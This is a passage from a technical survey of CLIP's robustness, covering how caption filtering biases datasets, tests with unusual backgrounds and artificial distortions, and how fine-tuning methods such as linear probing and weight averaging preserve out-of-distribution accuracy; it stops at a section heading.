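Filtering most clearly excludes images with non-English captions. Gadre and colleagues' basic filter, which checks for English, caption length and image size, removes more than three quarters of the pool. DataComp-1B also contains only English captions, because its image filter includes a language check. A photograph of a Jakarta street with an accurate Indonesian caption fails that check, so the dataset loses the picture as well as the text. The check is likely to remove more pictures of places where people usually write in other languages.

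A CLIP-score threshold can also remove correct English captions more often for some kinds of images than for others. Suppose the scores of correct captions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the mean is 0.30 for one kind of image but 0.27 for another because the scoring model handles it less well. A threshold of 0.28 then keeps 69% of the correct captions for the first kind and 40% for the second.

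Even an ideal CLIP model might select the wrong captions for drawings. In the invented example with dogs and sketches, the ideal scaled similarity between a dog sketch and the caption "a sketch" is 2.30, but with "a dog" it is −1.34. Raising the filter's threshold therefore removes "a dog" first, even though that caption would teach an encoder what the sketch depicts. The same caption scores 0.74 with a photograph of a dog, so the filter can keep it for the photograph but reject it for the sketch. LAION still contains many renditions after CLIP filtering, but the filter may leave them with less informative captions.

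The same mechanism can affect groups of people. *Who's in and who's out?* examines this effect in DataComp's CLIP filtering and warns that the toxicity filter applied beforehand may also disproportionately exclude data from certain identities. Gadre and colleagues removed about 19% of their downloaded pairs through checks for unsafe text and explicit images. A classifier that mistakes harmless text about a minority for abuse would remove that group's pictures before any test of caption quality.

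Gadre and colleagues also tested their trained models for bias. On geographically varied images, the models did better than ImageNet-trained ones but worse than models fine-tuned on diverse, curated data. The models also showed demographic biases when classifying faces, and adding outside datasets to the pool could increase the risk of misclassification. Problems therefore remain after filtering, but the tests don't show how much of the bias comes from the filter and how much was already in the web data.

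## Tests on unusual backgrounds and artificial distortions

Researchers can also test finished models, including OpenAI's CLIP, on pictures that are likely to cause errors. These tests show where a model goes wrong, but the cause is often hard to identify.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that tests designed around ImageNet models can miss weaknesses specific to CLIP. They built a test called CounterAnimal to find those weaknesses. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an application for recording wildlife. Its makers removed poor or ambiguous images by hand. One group shows animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and the other shows the same kinds of animal in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears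 on grass. A model that relies on the background, a spurious feature, should be less accurate on the second group.

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different encoders and training sets all picked up the misleading background cues, but the cues had only a limited influence on ImageNet models. On the project's web page, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they go further and call the ImageNet models more robust. They also argue from theory that CLIP's loss provides no extra protection against spurious features. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the loss can provide such protection, but only if the captions describe how the animals vary.

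Wang and colleagues report that larger encoders and better training data reduce the problem. Measurements from two later studies show how much the gap varies between models:

| Image encoder | Training data | Usual surroundings | Unusual surroundings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Not stated | 67.9% | 53.4% | 14.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | – | – | 15.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | – | – | About 10 |
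| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B, a larger relative of DFN-2B | – | – | About 6 |

The models trained on filtered data have smaller gaps, but this doesn't prove that they rely less on backgrounds, because gaps tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On the logit scale used for effective robustness, the ViT-B/16's two accuracies are 0.61 apart. A model with the same distance on that scale and 90% accuracy in usual surroundings would score 83% in unusual ones, a gap of only 7 points.

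Another problem with the comparison to ImageNet models is that, according to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), CounterAnimal's photographs were divided into two groups based on CLIP's accuracy. Selecting photographs that CLIP tends to misclassify would make it look worse than a model that makes different mistakes. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but much weaker evidence that ImageNet models are more robust in general. ImageNet-A has the reverse flaw, because it was built from an ImageNet model's errors.

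### Cutting out the animal

If unusual backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should disappear when the backgrounds do. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by isolating the animal in three steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines every object in the photograph.
2. For each object, the program paints everything else grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges it to full size.
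3. CLIP embeds each of these pictures, and the program picks one of them to classify as the animal.

The main version picks the picture that gives the correct class the highest probability. This requires knowing the correct class, so it can't serve as a practical classifier, but it helps separate the effect of the background from errors in finding the animal. Another version needs no labels and picks the picture for which a group of five CLIP models has the highest confidence.

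The researchers also tried AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that accepts the object's outline as an extra input channel. It still receives the background but can give it less weight.

| Model | Gap with the whole photograph | Gap with the animal isolated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, grey background | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14, outline as extra input | 17.0 points | 15.2 points |
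| DataComp ViT-L/14 | About 10 points | Almost unchanged |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14 | About 6 points | Almost unchanged |

Removing the background closed 43% of the gap for OpenAI's model. The version without labels gave nearly the same result, a gap of 8.8 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in unusual surroundings are also harder for other reasons, which could account for about 8 to 10 points.

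Even the 43% may overstate the effect of the background, because cropping also makes every animal about the same size. If the animals in unusual places were further from the camera, enlarging them would close part of the gap regardless of the background. AlphaCLIP's small change, by contrast, probably understates the effect, because that model can still use the background. A cut-out animal on plain grey is also an unusual picture, so it may cause errors that the original photograph would not.

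Backgrounds also matter in Waterbirds, a test that shows the same birds against water and against land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reported that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Because the birds stay the same, different poses or lighting can't explain these drops. The class names may exaggerate them, though, since "waterbird" contains a word for the background.

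Rubinstein and colleagues also tested the ViT-L/14 on the background subset of ImageNet-D. Isolating the object without using labels raised accuracy from 17.6% to 60.4%. On ImageNet-9, which mixes objects with random backgrounds, the same method lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%, apparently because it sometimes picked the wrong object. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when the correct label guided the choice of object.

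### Which part of the picture causes the error?

Agarwal and colleagues took another approach and asked which part of each photograph led CLIP to its wrong answer. Their method groups image patches with similar embeddings, so that one group might cover a bird and another the water around it. It then stops the encoder from using one group at a time and measures the drop in similarity between the image and the predicted class name. With s for the original similarity and $s_k$ for the similarity without group k, the group's weight is

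$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.30 with the whole picture, 0.22 without the bird, 0.26 without the water and 0.30 without the sky. The weights are 0.67 for the bird, 0.33 for the water and 0 for the sky. The researchers turned these weights into a heat map and compared it with outlines of the object and the background. An error counts as background-driven if the heat map mainly overlaps the background.

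The ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with usual surroundings and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the first group and 7.26% in the second, which is 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. They therefore account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, or about a tenth. Across both groups, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar classes, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences within classes, such as flamingos in contrasting poses in the two groups.

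This method can miss errors that the background helped to cause, because it explains the predicted class's score rather than its lead over the correct class. Suppose a spotted coat adds 0.20 to the similarity with both "jaguar" and "cheetah", the shape of the head adds 0.01 to "jaguar", and grassland adds 0.02 to "cheetah". CLIP predicts "cheetah", which scores 0.22 against 0.21 for "jaguar". The heat map highlights the coat, so the error counts as object-driven, even though replacing the grassland with forest would correct it.

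The researchers' own test, COVAR, suggests that such cases may be common. They took 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. The ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the edited pictures than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have altered the objects or made the pictures look artificial, so the new backgrounds may not account for the whole drop. But a drop this large would be hard to explain if backgrounds barely mattered.

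They then changed each edited picture in other ways, for example by flipping it, showing the object from another viewpoint or changing its size. The full set has 396,000 images, on which they evaluated 18 models, including these:

| Image encoder and training data | New background | New background and viewpoint | New background and size | Background-driven share of errors, new background | Same, new background and size |
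|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Changing the viewpoint or the size of the object cut accuracy roughly in half. The share of errors caused by the background stayed about the same with a new viewpoint but nearly doubled with a change of size. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the background caused errors on 7% of all images when only the background was new, and on 25% when the object's size changed too. Size and background therefore partly overlap as explanations, since an object that takes up less of the picture leaves more of the encoder's input as background.

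The evidence is weak for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that carefully selected training data reduce reliance on backgrounds. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B has a slightly lower background-driven share than the other two ViT-L/14 models in the table, but the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B has a higher share than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (23.6% versus 14.0%).

Waterbirds and COVAR show that CLIP uses backgrounds and that replacing them can change its answers. But CounterAnimal's gap is not a measure of this effect, because in every model that Rubinstein and colleagues tested, more than half of the gap remained after they isolated the animal. Pose, size and similar species probably explain much of what remained, though neither study measured how much each contributes.

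### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C is an older test that adds blur, noise, fog or compression faults to ImageNet photographs. Models trained only on clean photographs had to cope with these faults for the first time, but the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar images in LAION-400M by searching for the names of the faults. They therefore devised six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

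- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
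- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The researchers applied them to ImageNet test images from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 images per class, which produced 131,040 distorted images. They evaluated 58 vision models and two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the web-trained vision models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their training had covered the objects and the style of photography, and only the distortions were meant to be new.

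To check whether LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, the researchers used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the overall distributions of two sets of embeddings. If the sets have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

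The distance between the image embeddings of LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like the pre-training data than ImageNet-C is. But the distance describes whole datasets, so it doesn't rule out a small share of images in LAION that resemble those in LAION-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, are established kinds of digital art, and a small share of 400 million images could still be a large number. The embeddings also came from a CLIP model, which may represent unfamiliar distortions badly.

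Li and colleagues cite the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as further evidence that the dataset is out-of-distribution. This evidence is less convincing, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by hiding the object, and at the highest intensity the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of it.

### Models compared with people

A human comparison helps to separate unfamiliar pictures from those that are hard to recognise. In a laboratory experiment with 11,400 trials, nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to pick one of 16 icons, with a bonus for high accuracy. The practice pictures used different distortions so that the students could not learn the test distortions beforehand.

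| Distortion | ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 49.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 55.4% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
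| Stickers | 7.0% | 22.4% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Overall, the best models beat the "best person", a demanding standard that combines the best human score for each distortion and so need not describe any one participant. They did so on pictures that were probably unlike any in their training data. The distortions were also chosen partly because they were hard for current models, which should have favoured the humans. This is the strongest evidence so far that large web-trained models can cope with unfamiliar images, and near-copies in the training data can't easily explain it.

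CLIP's lead is narrower. Its ViT-L/14 beats the best human score on only two of the six distortions. Without the luminance checkerboard, it would average 49.7%, compared with 53.6% for the best human scores and 45.8% for the average person. EVA-G would still lead with 61.5%. The EVA models were trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help them with covered objects.

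A model can do well on LAION-C without caption training. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet collection, averaged 47.1%, about the same as the average person. It beat two CLIP models of modest size, a ViT-B/32 (36.4%) and a ConvNeXt-B (42.3%). The models also differ in architecture and resolution, so these figures can't isolate the effect of captions, but they make it unlikely that captions alone explain the high scores.

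The models also seem to recognise the pictures differently from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often a model and a person are right or wrong on the same images with how often they would be by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two observers are each right on 60% of images, their expected chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. An observed agreement of 66% then gives κ = 0.29. The models' κ values reached only about 0.45, where 1 means that two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

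One difference may be that some models use the background better. When stickers cover nearly the whole object, a strip of water can still suggest a boat. Li and colleagues suspect that some models use such cues, but they did not test this. Relying on the background would lower a model's score on CounterAnimal and raise it on LAION-C, so it makes a model more robust only when the background still matches the object at test time.

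### Can models learn to solve LAION-C?

The models' remaining errors could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To find out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-H/14 on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images, using the same six distortions:

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
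| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the pictures clearly contain enough information to be recognised. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, and on glitched images it rose from 47.1% to 93.4%. On the most intense mosaics it rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so some of those may be close to unrecognisable.

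The figures for shapes and stickers are less certain. The paper's breakdown by intensity implies averages of 12.3% and 45.4% before fine-tuning, but its summary gives 64.4% and 24.6%. Fine-tuning improves accuracy on both distortions whichever figures are correct, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

The fine-tuned model has not become better at handling unfamiliar distortions in general, because it was trained on the ones in the test. It may also have learned cues that people would not use. The experiment does show that much of the original model's difficulty arose because it had not learned to interpret these pictures, and that training on examples of a distortion can largely remove that difficulty. Adding renditions to the training data had a similar effect on performance on drawings.

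### Ambiguous names and words in pictures

Some of CLIP's errors have less to do with an unusual picture than with the words used to classify it. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for these errors inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders to split CLIP's image representations into up to 30,000 components. Then they estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity between an image and a class name. If $a_j$ is the activation of component j and y is the similarity, the contribution is approximately

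$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each component usually contributed to the similarity between real examples and the class name. Then, in images from outside the class that had a high similarity to its name, they flagged any component whose contribution was far above normal. For example, if the real examples of "crane" are birds, a component that responds to metal beams might usually add 0.01 to the similarity, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it adds 0.06 for a picture of a building site, it is five standard deviations above normal, which exceeds the usual threshold of three.

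After checking the flagged components by hand, Dreyer and colleagues had found more than 220 failures, which they sorted into four kinds:

- **Ambiguous words**, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.
- **Compound names**, such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may match one of the words without showing the animal.
- **Text in images**, where a written word makes CLIP respond as if the object were there.
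- **Spurious cues**, which often accompany a class but do not define it.

These are the results of a deliberate search, so they don't show how often CLIP makes such errors in ordinary use.

The researchers then tested how well four sizes of CLIP encoder could tell real examples of a class from these misleading images. They compared zero-shot classifiers with linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings. The zero-shot classifiers were more robust to spurious cues but much worse at handling ambiguous names and text in images. Larger encoders did better overall.

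The advantage on spurious cues makes sense because a linear classifier can learn accidental patterns from its labelled training data. Adding a red tint to the images lowered one such skin cancer classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, because it had learned to associate red with harmless lesions.

Ambiguous names are harmful for a different reason. A zero-shot classifier represents "crane" with a single embedding, which has to be similar to both birds and machines, even though the image encoder may represent both kinds of crane well. A linear classifier trained on labelled pictures of birds doesn't use the word, so the ambiguity doesn't affect it.

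The errors caused by text in images come partly from the image embedding. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title of a book or the name on a shop sign, so an encoder can reduce the contrastive loss by learning to read. Adding the word "dog" to a picture of a cat then makes its embedding more similar to that of the phrase "a photo of a dog". But linear classifiers using the same embeddings handled these pictures better, so the embeddings must still contain information that helps to distinguish an object from its written name.

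Adding a phrase such as "an image of" before the class name made zero-shot classifiers more robust to text in images. It helped less with ambiguous words, which is unsurprising because "an image of a crane" is just as ambiguous as "crane".

### A 2026 audit

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, examined 22 models, including several versions of CLIP and its newer relative SigLIP 2. Their classification tests included photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, generated pictures of animals in odd situations, and ImageNet-A. To generate the animal pictures, they started with 20 prompts for each animal and repeatedly altered and recombined them, keeping those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. One prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

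SigLIP 2 was the most robust in nearly all the classification tests and did best overall in segmentation and answering questions about images. Text in images therefore harms some current encoders less than it harms OpenAI's CLIP. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better-chosen training data may explain the difference, but SigLIP 2 was also trained with a different loss, so the comparison doesn't show the cause.

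CLIP scored 38.25% on the generated animals, even though there were only ten classes. The pictures were selected to cause errors, so this score is weak evidence of how often CLIP would fail on ordinary pictures of animals in fog or in clothes.

The audit also covered versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned with adversarial training to resist tiny pixel changes. These models were often worse than ordinary CLIP, with 34.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on objects with misleading labels. Taori and colleagues had found a similar drawback in ImageNet models. Training a model to resist one kind of change evidently does not prepare it for others, and may make it handle them worse.

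## What fine-tuning keeps, loses and cannot repair

Training a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet labels lowered CLIP's accuracy on other kinds of images, and full fine-tuning can lower it further. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% zero-shot to 81.3%, but it fell from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R and from 49.8% to 36.7% on ImageNet-A.

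### How a random final layer distorts features

An image encoder has no list of classes, so people who fine-tune one usually add a final layer that turns its features into class scores. This layer starts with random weights, and training adjusts it and the encoder together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces the loss of out-of-distribution accuracy to this step. While the final layer is still wrong, the encoder changes to compensate, but mainly for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data.

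Their proof covers a linear model. An encoder B turns the input x into features Bx, and the final layer v combines these into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. Let X be a matrix with one training input per row, and let Y hold the correct answers. For the squared loss, the gradient for the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if a direction u is orthogonal to every training input (Xu = 0), training never changes the features Bu.

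Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and that the pre-trained encoder outputs a single feature, x₁ + x₂. This feature is perfect and only needs doubling. In the fine-tuning data, however, x₂ is always zero. With the final layer starting at zero and very small training steps, the results are:

| Method | Encoder's output | Final layer | Complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
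| Linear probe | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.60x₁ + x₂ | 1.25 | 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. But when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the fully fine-tuned model gives 1.25 instead of the correct answer, 2. Its encoder still treats x₂ as it did before fine-tuning. The error comes from the final layer, whose weight stopped at 1.25 instead of reaching 2 because the encoder's weight on x₁ grew during training.

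Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that the squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ on shifted data satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_*\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_*\rVert)^2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

Here φ measures how far the initial final layer is from the correct one, ε is the error in the pre-trained features, k is the number of features and $w_*$ is the vector of true weights. θ is the largest angle between the pre-trained features and the directions missing from the training data, and σ is small if the shifted inputs hardly vary in some direction. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early can't avoid the problem. The bound is positive only when the pre-trained features are good and the initial final layer is bad enough.

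### Linear probing before fine-tuning

One remedy is to start with a better final layer, by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example above, the probe fits the training data exactly, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method avoids distortion when the pre-trained features are perfect, and they also tested it on real networks, whose features are imperfect.

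The experiments used CLIP for ImageNet and several pre-trained encoders, including CLIP, for the other tasks. The table gives averages over all the tests and separate results for two of the tests under distribution shift. The DomainNet experiment trained models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a close imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Method | Standard tests | Shifted tests | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
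|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing followed by fine-tuning had the best average on both in-distribution and shifted tests. The linear probe's lead over full fine-tuning on shifted data comes mostly from three of the ten tests: DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely resemble the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning beat the probe.

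The theory also correctly predicted two other results. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test itself to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. With a weaker encoder, full fine-tuning did better than the probe on shifted images from an animal dataset, scoring 71% compared with 66%.

Feature measurements support the theory less strongly. On the same animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data don't move at all. Real shifted images have much in common with the training images, so their features move too. Starting fine-tuning from a linear probe reduced both distances to about 0.001.

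CLIP can be fine-tuned without a random final layer, because the embeddings of the class names can serve as that layer's initial weights. Wortsman and colleagues started this way. Their ViT-B/16 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as Kumar and colleagues' fully fine-tuned one (81.3% versus 81.7%), but it scored 65.6% on ImageNet-R instead of 52.4%. The zero-shot model scores 77.6% on ImageNet-R, so the better starting layer may have prevented about half of the loss. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups' training settings differed in other ways, but a random final layer evidently can't explain all of the loss.

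### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy works after fine-tuning. They take the zero-shot model's weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned model's weights θ₁, and average each weight with its counterpart:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

They call this WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It adds no cost when the model is in use, since the result is a single network, and trying another value of α requires no retraining. The table gives results for their largest CLIP model, a ViT-L/14:

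| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 68.5% | 77.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

The averaged model beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on every test. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered accuracy on sketches by 3.0 points, but averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised it to 3.8 points above the zero-shot model. Fine-tuning on photographs must therefore have taught the model something useful for sketches, while also doing damage that outweighed the gain.

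It is surprising that averaging the weights works, because averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network no better than chance. Here θ₁ started from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues connect this to earlier findings about networks that share part of their training, but they do not explain exactly why it happens.

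When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose that for a sketch of a dog, the zero-shot model gives "dog" a score of 5 and "cat" 1, while the fine-tuned model gives them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", so the combined model gives the right answer because the zero-shot model was more confident. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, which is the pattern averaging needs to work well.

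Averaging also protects against a poor choice of learning rate, which standard testing on ImageNet can miss. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but differed by as much as 8 points on shifted images. The choice of α matters much less, since the best value improved average accuracy on shifted images by only 0.5 points over α = 0.5.

One might expect averaging to help only where the pre-trained model was already accurate, but the results on other tasks contradict this:

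| Shifted test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW: satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| iWildCam: animals at new camera traps, F1 score | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| YTBB-Robust: neighbouring video frames | 95.8% | 66.5% | 89.7% |

The zero-shot model does poorly on satellite and camera-trap images, but averaging it with the fine-tuned model still improved on the fine-tuned model alone on both. This is probably because zero-shot accuracy also depends on the class names, and an encoder may represent an animal well even if the image embedding doesn't match the animal's name. On YTBB-Robust, averaging recovered most of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost but still scored below the zero-shot model, so a fixed α of 0.5 isn't always the best choice.

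None of these tests uses a domain known to be absent from pre-training. If the encoder learned nothing useful about a domain, the old weights have nothing to restore. The method also needs a pre-trained model with its own classifier. For encoders trained without text, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) used a linear probe instead.

### Newer methods

Most recent methods try to limit the damage during fine-tuning. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) aims to preserve the geometric structure of the embeddings. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) restricts changes to the function the model computes. It reports consistent accuracy gains on standard and shifted data when it combines this restriction with ensembling methods such as weight averaging.

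*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) introduces a method called GRACE and compares it with older methods on the same model, a CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column gives average accuracy on adversarial tests, which include both images with tiny pixel changes made to fool the model and unaltered photographs that models often get wrong, such as those in ImageNet-A.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Adversarial tests |
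|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.35% | 57.44% | 8.82% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 74.86% | 56.59% | 8.95% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20% | 58.05% | 9.04% |
| TPGM, another robust fine-tuning method | 74.13% | 57.56% | 8.89% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 57.01% | 22.44% |

GRACE's clear advantage is on the adversarial tests. On the shifted tests, it beats standard fine-tuning by only 0.4 points and does slightly worse than the zero-shot model, while WiSE-FT, the 2021 averaging method, still scores highest. WiSE-FT loses 4.7 points on ImageNet here but gained slightly in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, so its results depend on the model or the settings. TPGM keeps most of the ImageNet gain with almost no change in shifted accuracy. GRACE's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the differences on shifted images are too small to show clearly which method is best.

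### Extrapolation and bias

All these methods depend on the pre-trained model having something worth preserving. Preserving it doesn't help when the model learns a misleading cue from the fine-tuning data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) divides distribution shifts into two kinds to explain why pre-training helps with some and not others.

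In an out-of-support shift, the test contains inputs that could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution. A classifier fine-tuned on daytime photographs and tested on nighttime ones has to extrapolate. In an in-support shift, the test contains the same kinds of input as the fine-tuning data, but in different proportions. For example, 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the pattern reversed in the test. The model has seen cats outdoors, but it can still fail because it learned to rely on the background.

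Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a simple result for logistic regression. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs vary only within a subspace W, and the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat w=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The term w\* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pre-training affects the result only through the part of $w_{\text{init}}$ at right angles to W.

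Suppose a classifier scores "cat" using weights on three features: the animal's shape, an indoor background, and darkness. Pre-training sets these weights to 2, 0 and 0, so the classifier ignores background and lighting. The fine-tuning photographs are all taken in daylight, and most of the cats are indoors. If the loss is lowest with weights of 1.5 for shape and 1 for background, fine-tuning ends there whatever the initial values were, and the classifier now relies on the background. The weight on darkness stays at 0 because none of the fine-tuning photographs are dark, so the classifier still works at night.

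Under the formula, if pre-training had wrongly given darkness a weight of 3, fine-tuning in daylight would have kept that weight too. By this reasoning, a flaw in a CLIP encoder can survive fine-tuning wherever the new data don't cover it. This fits the LAION-C results, where training on examples of the distortions removed most of the errors. It may also help explain why Chen and colleagues still found harm from swapped captions after fully fine-tuning a ViT-B/16.

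### Testing the distinction

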